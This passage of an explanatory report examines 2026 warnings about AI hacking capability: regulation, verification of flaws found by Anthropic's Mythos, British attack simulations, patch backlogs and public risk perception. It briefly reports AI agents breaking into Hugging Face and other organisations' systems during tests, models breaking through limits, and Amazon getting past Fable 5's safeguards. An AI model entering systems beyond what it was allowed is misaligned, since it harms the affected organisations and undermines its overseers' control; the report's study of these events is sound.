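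A rule that developers must keep an off switch is easier to check than a rule that they must be safe. But someone must still decide when to use the switch, and it would not shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

Since August, the European Union has been able to inspect models before their release in Europe, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Its AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes shared code. The company also had not said whether it had told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute blames this partly on uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers.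 A binding law may produce little information if companies can reasonably read it as not applying to them.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei welcomed it as similar to the outside evaluation Anthropic had already begun. The Common Dreams opinion piece called it close to laughable because the companies would still judge themselves.

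The accord may have some effect, because a company that ignores its promises to a president could lose his goodwill, and an outside auditor might find something embarrassing. But no court can enforce it, and it gives officials no power to stop a model. Amodei himself argues that promises like these are too weak.

#### The next Congress

Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January, which makes new laws more likely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected Democratic leaders to push for legislation, perhaps against White House resistance.

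The measures closest to passing at the end of November concerned China. Lawmakers were negotiating over three export bills that they might add to an annual defence law, according to The Business Times. The bills would track Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported them. Amodei argues that a larger lead over China would give American developers time to be careful, though the bills would not require them to use it that way.

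### Disclosure laws in the states

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose information but does not let the state block models. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents.

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify". Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early, and acting too late if they wait for better evidence. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose their reasons, and the state can check their claims. Officials still have to settle important details, including how much a framework must contain and which incident reports need urgent attention. The Carnegie group also thinks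 the state needs more people who can evaluate models, and a plan for AI that improves itself.

Companies might do only what the law requires. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. If so, someone who read only the legal framework would learn less about how the company makes its decisions. Anthropic publishes both, so the public can compare them.

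New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If more states adopted such laws, more officials could demand an explanation when a developer's announcement is inconsistent with its published framework.

### What officials were responding to

The financial authorities responded mainly to Anthropic's announcement. They had no attack on a bank to investigate, and they wanted access or a briefing because they could not examine Mythos themselves. Britain was an exception, since its AI Security Institute tested the model. The announcement got officials' attention, as supporters of public warnings had hoped, but gave them no new powers.

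The Commerce Department acted on a specific demonstration by Amazon that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials might have shown less interest in a few minor flaws if Anthropic had not spent the spring explaining how dangerous a model of this class could be. The company had warned in April that the consequences could be severe, so it was poorly placed to object to the government's concern in June. But the timing alone isn't enough to determine how much the earlier warning influenced the order.

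Incidents did more to produce bills in Congress. The Kill Switch Act followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Sanders and Casar introduced their ban after a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all broken through limits. Astra's announcement in August came too soon after those incidents for anyone to separate its effect from theirs. The same is true of the White House accord, which also followed Amodei's first call for a slower pace.

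The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53 about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Both governments acted while researchers still considered the dangers largely hypothetical, so both had legal powers ready when developers began to report real ones.

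## Whether the announced dangers were real and the delay was used

When banks and governments responded to Mythos in April, they had to rely mostly on Anthropic's description of it. By November, outside firms had reviewed thousands of the reported flaws, maintainers had fixed some of them, and British and American testers had published results. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of real flaws has held up well, but its severity ratings less so. Maintainers have fixed flaws in open-source software far more slowly than the models have found them.

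### The flaws that people confirmed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list host, quoted part of the count for 22 May, and Anthropic published more figures that day in its first update on Project Glasswing.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
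| Candidates people had reviewed | 1,752 (only ones the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that were real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports sent to maintainers, some without outside review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 (6% of reports) | 629 (12% of reports) |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that no one has checked yet. The largest numbers therefore count possible flaws, and people had followed up only 17% of them by November. The outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, which implies a false-positive rate of about 6%. Heidy Khlaaf had complained in April that Anthropic gave no such rate. The 94% is probably slightly high, because the firms counted a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or its maintainer was unlikely to fix it. Anthropic also prioritized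 the most severe findings for review, so the unreviewed ones may be less reliable. The November totals include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos.

When Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos had found thousands of flaws, contractors had reviewed only 198 reports. Outsiders have since confirmed about 6,000 flaws in open-source software alone. That count excludes Windows and macOS, which are not open-source, so it can't settle the claim that Mythos found flaws in every major operating system. It does include flaws in Linux and FreeBSD, which are open-source.

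For commercial software, most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's partners. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical severity. Its team thought the model's false-positive rate was lower than that of human testers. Anthropic relayed these results, and outsiders can't check most of them.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's records with each other nearly five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. He found 421 patched flaws reported in Anthropic's summary but only 202 listed in its detailed ledger. The ledger also marked 245 findings as withdrawn, more than it marked as fixed, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real.

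His doubt about the 91.4% is weaker than it looks, because most findings in the ledger had not yet been repaired. The withdrawals were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, about the share expected if 91% of findings were real. But the gap between 421 and 202 makes the records hard to rely on. In July, Garrity (2026) had also complained in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that Anthropic had not updated the ledger since May, although more than 150 findings had passed their publication deadline.

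### How severe they were

In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the reports they checked. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, and they gave only 62.4% of them either rating. Garrity later compared the ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave to the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe.

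These percentages come from different sets of flaws, so they don't show a trend. Still, the maintainers, who knew the programs best, were the least alarmed. They know which parts of a program an attacker can reach, though they may also have reason to play down faults in their own work.

The claim of thousands of severe flaws is probably still true after the correction. By late May, Mythos had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical, and if only half of those ratings were right, about 3,100 severe flaws would remain.

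Individual cases vary widely, which is consistent with the figures. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false positives, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, Mythos found a way to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

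### What the British tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos on AISI's own tasks, so the results don't depend on Anthropic's choice of examples. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the hardest of four levels, which is for experts, typically people with more than ten years' experience.

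Each of those tasks tests a narrow skill, but a real attack on a company involves a long series of steps, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos's success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

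Mythos failed on a second network, which was built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

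These networks were much easier than many real targets. The model started with access, so it didn't have to break in. Nobody was watching for intruders, there was no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The designers had also made sure there was a path through each network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test networks may be fairly close to that of a small firm with old software and no security staff, but they should not resemble a large bank's.

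AISI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree about how sudden the advance was. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than that trend. The Forum sees no sudden jump. It points out that researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a programming benchmark would reach 87% a year later, and they were about right. But that benchmark covers ordinary software engineering, so the forecast could be accurate even if hacking skill had risen faster.

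### How much defenders repaired

In May Anthropic gave several reasons for the small number of patches, including that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and said it expected many more soon. By 2 November, 164 days later, the number of patched flaws had risen from 97 to 629. Even if all 629 were among the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, only 39% of those 1,596 would have had a known patch.

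The true figure could be somewhat better. Anthropic doesn't learn of every repair, and it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. But the backlog has clearly grown, from 1,499 reports without a known patch in May to 4,458 in November, because Anthropic sent reports more than six times as fast as patches appeared. At the rate patches appeared in those months, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog. This extrapolation assumes that Anthropic sends no more reports and that every existing one needs a repair.

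The delay comes from work that people still do by hand. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it, and write a report. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had sent out only 1,862 reports from that process. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many others.

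Holding reports back is risky because attackers may find the same flaws, as other defenders have. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes one case in which the company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

Companies repaired their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Business customers using a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AISI reports that it ran a similar exercise on its own research platform and in two weeks fixed several faults, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

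The effect also appears in public records. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. The count measures discoveries, so it is weak evidence of how many machines became safer.

Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so its users could repair their code with it whether or not Anthropic withheld Mythos. Anthropic believes the warning prompted some of them to start, and it may have. If so, part of the benefit came from the warning and would have followed even without a long delay.

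### The time the delay bought

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and launched Claude Fable 5 to the public 63 days later, on 9 June, as Nolan reported. Several other intervals help show whether that delay was long enough.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Average time to patch a severe flaw that Mythos found, as of May | 14 |
| Customary wait between a patch and publication of the flaw | about 45 |
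| **Mythos announcement to Fable 5's public launch** | **63** |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use by attackers, first half of 2026 | 80 |
| Customary deadline for publishing an unpatched flaw | 90 |
| Mythos announcement to the due date for Kimi K3's parameters | 111 |
| Four to seven months from the Mythos announcement | 122 to 214 |

The 63 days before the launch were just enough in the best case. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April and took two weeks to patch the flaw would have finished on 21 April. Users would then have had about 45 days to install the patch before the details became public on 5 June, four days before the launch. But when Anthropic gave the two-week average, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported. The average presumably covers only patched flaws, which would tend to be the ones that were quick to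 fix. A maintainer who used the full 90 days would have finished on 6 July, after Fable 5 went on sale.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but remain unpatched on some devices. Defenders therefore needed time to install fixes as well as develop them, and a hospital or factory may have to test an update before installing it.

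The 63 days also don't fully measure how fast the danger spread. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from cybersecurity tasks. If those safeguards worked, defenders had longer than 63 days. But Anthropic did not fully control how long they had. GPT-5.5, which customers could buy with safeguards in place, matched the first version of Mythos on the corporate network test. By late July, testers had seen four publicly released closed models finish that test, although the testers had switched off the safeguards.

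#### When open models catch up

Defenders lose more of their head start when attackers can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open models take to match closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on narrow tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks and did less well on the simulated networks. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

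If the same lag applied to Mythos, an open model would have matched it between 7 August and 7 November 2026. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. If the extrapolation holds, the 63 days before Fable 5's launch covered about half of the shortest likely head start.

An early result suggests the lag was in roughly the right range. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, whose developer had promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. The model took over the corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts and completed 17 steps on average, slightly more than Opus 4.6 and fewer than the first version of Mythos. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps by then. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tests on a browser engine, it never managed to run code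 of its choice, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks.

Within four months of the Mythos announcement, people could expect to download a model that sometimes completed the same simulated attack as Mythos. They could not yet get one that matched Mythos at building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

### Attacks by people

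Discoveries of flaws surged in the first half of 2026, but the figures show no matching surge in attacks. Garrity identified 495 flaws newly known to be exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. He also looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

The numbers for Glasswing alone were smaller. In April VulnCheck found only one public record of a flaw that explicitly credited the project. By July Garrity had linked 126 published flaws to it, and attackers were known to have used one of them, a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost. He concluded that people had overhyped AI's skill at finding flaws relative to the evidence so far, but that the risk was not imaginary.

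His figures are only a partial answer to the question. They track what happened to flaws that AI helped to find, so they wouldn't include attacks in which a criminal used a model to exploit an old flaw or write a better phishing e-mail. Anthropic also told maintainers about its findings before publishing them, which should keep the number of attacks low if the project works. The figures stop at the end of June, before anyone could download Kimi K3.

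The evidence on whether attackers became faster is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. AI could have contributed by making exploits faster to write. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. That drop would be surprising if criminals had suddenly become much better at finding unknown flaws.

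The security company Recorded Future (2026) examined actual attacks and found that AI-enabled threats had become more visible in the first half of the year, but that attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods. Fully autonomous operations had not replaced those methods.

Later reports may change this assessment. In mid-November, one Fortune headline described bank accounts and airline tickets as under attack from "rogue AI", and another quoted an expert who feared a "vulnpocalypse" after four major American systems broke in six days. Headlines can't establish whether criminals used a model comparable to Mythos, or whether AI caused the failures, but they are reason not to assume that the autumn was as quiet as the spring.

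### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their cyber skills, without a criminal directing them or a customer misusing a product. The break-in is better evidence than AISI's simulations that these models can harm a real organisation, because Hugging Face was a working company with its own systems to protect. However, one success doesn't show how often such attacks fail, and it is weak evidence of what customers could do with released products, which have stronger safeguards.

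Anthropic's models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. One of the company's four known incidents happened in January, three months before it announced Mythos. There was also an incident in government testing, during 122 runs in which AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks. AISI published a technical report on the incident.

Anthropic's April warning was mainly about attackers getting hold of such a model. These incidents don't show that this happened, but they support the warning's claim about what such a model can do.

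### Judging harm that didn't happen

A year with few attacks can't by itself show whether Anthropic's warning in April was accurate. Attacks would be rare if Anthropic had exaggerated, but also if it was right and defenders repaired the most dangerous flaws before attackers could find them. The better defenders respond, the fewer attacks there are to show that the danger was real.

A rise in attacks would also be hard to interpret. It could happen because the warning was accurate and repairs came too late, or because criminals had found an unrelated method. Even if the warning was accurate, the delay could have been useless, for example if maintainers ignored the reports or no attacker would have used the model anyway.

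Researchers could learn more by looking for evidence that would appear only if the warning was accurate, such as a difference in break-ins between patched and unpatched machines. If the flaws were dangerous, attackers should get into some unpatched machines but fail on similar patched ones, whereas they would ignore both if the flaws were mostly trivial. Owners who install updates quickly also tend to be more careful in other ways, so the comparison has to account for that.

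Thousands of flaws still have no known patch, and what happens to them will be another test of whether the danger was real. Attackers can now search the same programs with strong open-weight models. If they find and use many of these flaws, the danger was real and the repairs were too slow. Anthropic probably overstated how useful the flaws were to attackers if they remain unused after capable models have been widely available for a year or two.

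Researchers could test the danger without waiting for an attack. In a sealed laboratory, they could give a newer open-weight model the versions of programs that were in use on 7 April and ask it to find and exploit the flaws that Anthropic has since revealed. The model must not have seen the published details in training. If it succeeds, an attacker could have done the same to an unrepaired program. The date when an open model first succeeds would also indicate how long a head start defenders had.

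To judge the delay separately from the warning, researchers would need to count the severe flaws that maintainers repaired during the head start and that someone else later found independently. Those repairs are the most likely to have prevented an attack. Anthropic's ledger contains some of the dates needed for this count, but researchers would first have to reconcile its totals with the company's summary.

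## How people take in warnings about AI

Researchers may need years to establish how dangerous the flaws Mythos found were. Most people who heard Anthropic's warning probably made up their minds within days, and few of them read the technical account. Psychologists and sociologists have studied reactions to news of hazards since the 1970s, mainly with nuclear power, chemicals and storms. Their work bears on two complaints about AI announcements: that they frighten people more than the danger warrants, and that each warning not followed by harm will make people ignore the next.

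### Dread, unfamiliarity and outrage

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, a psychologist in Oregon, and his colleagues asked several groups of people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. The other groups' rankings did not follow even their own estimates of deaths, since they guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list.

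In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic traced the difference to two sets of qualities. People dread a hazard if they can't control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if its risks and benefits fall on different people. They find a hazard unfamiliar if it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. These findings are averages over groups. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, later found that such qualities explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals, so the theory predicts which hazards will alarm the public better than it predicts who will be alarmed.

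Slovic's finding applies most directly to how an announcement describes the harm. Anthropic's launch post for Mythos describes unknown flaws in systems nearly everyone uses, which is high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic's results suggest that many readers would have been just as alarmed if Anthropic had added a low estimate of the damage. Their alarm would not necessarily have been foolish, because Slovic thought that ordinary people's idea of risk includes fairness and rare disasters, which a count of yearly deaths omits. A technology this new also has no long record of deaths to count.

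In the 1980s, Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, expressed a similar idea as risk = hazard + outrage. Hazard is the harm that experts expect. Outrage is how upset people are, which depends on whether they chose the risk, whether they think it is fair and whether the people in charge seem honest. The formula is a rule of thumb, and nobody can actually add the two terms. It is useful because too little outrage and too much outrage need different remedies. If people ignore a serious hazard, someone should alarm them. If they are furious about a small one, more data will not help much, and the company should listen, apologise or give up some control.

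The European banks left waiting for access to Mythos, a restricted model, faced a hazard because they couldn't use it to search their own systems for flaws. They also had a grievance, because American banks got it first. Publishing much better evidence about software flaws would not have resolved that grievance for Anthropic.

### How a warning spreads, and who is believed

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how a warning changes as it spreads. Reporters, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends pick out parts of the message, add an interpretation and pass it on. Their reactions have further effects, such as a fall in share prices, a new law or distrust of a whole industry. The process can also reduce concern, as Kasperson's group thought it had for smoking and for radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses.

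People are more likely to pass on a headline number than any other part of an AI announcement. Anthropic's launch post reported "thousands" of flaws, and that figure spread much further than the doubts about severity in the company's technical account. Similarly, headlines in 2019 left out most of OpenAI's hedges about GPT-2. In the encryption scare of November 2026, people had no announcement to pass on, so they shared guesses.

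The framework describes such episodes better than it predicts them, since almost any outcome can count as amplification or its opposite. "Amplification" also implies a correct level of concern to compare with, and nobody knows what that level is for AI.

For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked 103 students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and rate how 45 invented news events would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Slovic suggested several reasons: an accident is a visible event while a year without one is not, people find sources of bad news more believable, and people who distrust a company avoid the contact that might change their minds. The only good news that had a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had legal authority to shut the plant down.

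Anthropic reversed its hidden limit on Fable 5 within a day, but if Slovic is right, the reversal won back less trust than the concealment lost. He would also expect people to be unimpressed by a statement that outside testers had examined a model, and more impressed if the testers could stop its release. The evidence for these predictions comes from a small group of students guessing how they would feel about imaginary events, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

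Developers may not have much public trust left to lose. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how AI gets built and used, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independence*. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities told pollsters in May 2026 that AI companies encourage people to use AI partly to increase the companies' own power.

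Dario Amodei's frequent warnings about AI do not seem to have spared him the distrust that other technology executives face. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports on an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab, in which more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust him to act responsibly with AI, while about 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. This doesn't show that his warnings reduced trust in him, as some respondents may not have known who he was.

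People who distrust Anthropic might dismiss its warning as advertising, or they might believe the warning and doubt that Anthropic will contain the danger. The second reaction seems common. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

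### False alarms

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI often say that they are crying wolf. The best-known evidence that crying wolf does damage comes from tornado warnings. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows, and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, relates casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to the recent false alarm rate in the area each one struck, using regression to control for other things that affect casualties, such as the tornado's strength.

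Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where there had been more false alarms. When the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a sizeable but not unusual difference), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. False alarms added roughly as many casualties as earlier warnings prevented, so forecasters could not save lives just by issuing more warnings.

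They inferred from casualties, however, that people had stopped listening. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) instead used four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The actual false-alarm rate in their county was unrelated to their impressions and did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. People may overstate how sensibly they would act in a storm, which is a reason to give the casualty figures more weight. Even so, the two studies together leave the effect of false alarms less certain than the proverb suggests.

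There are also several reasons to doubt that the result carries over to AI:

- A resident learns within an hour or so whether a tornado came. Nobody can say when a warning about an AI model has expired, and if no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked.
- Tornado warnings are frequent enough for people to form a habit of ignoring them. There have been only a few AI announcements on the scale of Mythos.
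- A tornado warning tells people in a named area to take shelter. Most people who read about Mythos had little to do but install updates, so they had no obvious response to give up.
- The National Weather Service doesn't sell tornadoes. A reader who suspects a developer's motives may discount its first warning, before there has been any false alarm.

The comparison fits software maintainers much better than the public. Maintainers receive many separate reports, each calling for action, and they soon find out which were wrong, as the curl project did with three of the five reports it received from Mythos. A volunteer who has spent several evenings on false reports could easily put off reading the next one, which might be serious.

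OpenAI confirmed the Critical level 25 days after its early warning about Astra, so that warning was not a false alarm. A single success doesn't settle whether "cannot rule out" is a good basis for warning people. If OpenAI used the phrase ten times and confirmed the danger twice, its false-alarm rate would be 80%, slightly higher than the rate for tornado warnings. The warnings could still be worthwhile if each one gave defenders useful time and the people who received them understood that most would be false alarms.

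### Experiments on AI messages

Some critics worry less about how often developers issue warnings than about the words they use. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that arguments about AI tend to concern three questions: how developers make it, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it down. The second question matters for announcements because a report that a model "escaped" or "deceived" its testers can lead readers to imagine that the model has intentions.

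Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's views of it. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 responses that passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of published material, and answered questions again. The researchers randomly assigned people to texts about either language models or recommendation systems, in either a human-like or a plain version. The human-like version, for instance, stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The content was otherwise the same.

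The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it is good for society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. They did not rule out small effects, or larger ones from reading such language every day for years.

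A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they took a worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou's team calculated Bayes factors, which measure how strong the evidence is that views changed, not how much they changed. The answers on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not, and the answers on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely.

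There was evidence that the articles made little or no difference to how much people blamed developers for harm, or to whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though such articles are about something close to that. Some of the change in answers about safety testing could come from the questions, because Hou and colleagues asked different ones before and after the reading, always in the same order. The test for this group also compared people only with their own earlier answers, not with people who had read something else.

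*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger change. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He gave a 13-minute talk, responded to counterarguments from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department in a 35-minute conversation, and then took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

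The 20-point rise in the median overstates how much people changed their minds. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

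Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may have had more to learn or fewer objections ready, but ten experts are too few to support much of a conclusion.

There was no control group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after an hour on another subject, or after a talk by a sceptic. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. They also started out far more worried than most specialists. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Some people may have felt expected to give a higher number after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous.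 The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the result.

The two studies make it plausible that an explicit account of danger changes some opinions immediately, and that its content matters more than whether the writer uses human-like verbs. But neither study used a company's announcement, varied who gave the warning, or measured what people did afterwards or whether their new opinions lasted a week.

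### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted developers to slow down but not stop, and they were hopeful about scientific advances. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that week, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans.

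ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about particular dangers in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results. Overall, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, though people were evenly divided on whether it was good for them personally. The shares who saw a "high risk" were:

| Possible consequence of AI's growth | See a high risk |
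|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first, with majorities in every party and age group, and it is the danger that Anthropic and OpenAI had spent the year announcing. Their announcements may not be the reason, because the same people had also heard that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and hacking is a familiar crime that people understand without an AI company explaining it. Extinction came last, which doesn't fit a simple reading of Slovic, since it ought to inspire the most dread. People were presumably judging how likely each outcome was as well as how bad. Even so, a third of the country saw a high risk of extinction, which is a remarkable number.

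### The missing before-and-after poll

A pollster would have to ask the same question just before and just after an announcement to learn how it affected public opinion. No poll described here did that for a single release, though some came fairly close.

The closest to a before-and-after comparison is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July. Anthropic announced Mythos and launched Fable 5 between the two rounds. Reuters/Ipsos ran polls in August and September, before and after Astra's release. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* describes a poll that began ten days after the Mythos announcement, but it gives no earlier result for comparison. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reports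 on a Quinnipiac poll taken just before the Mythos announcement.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
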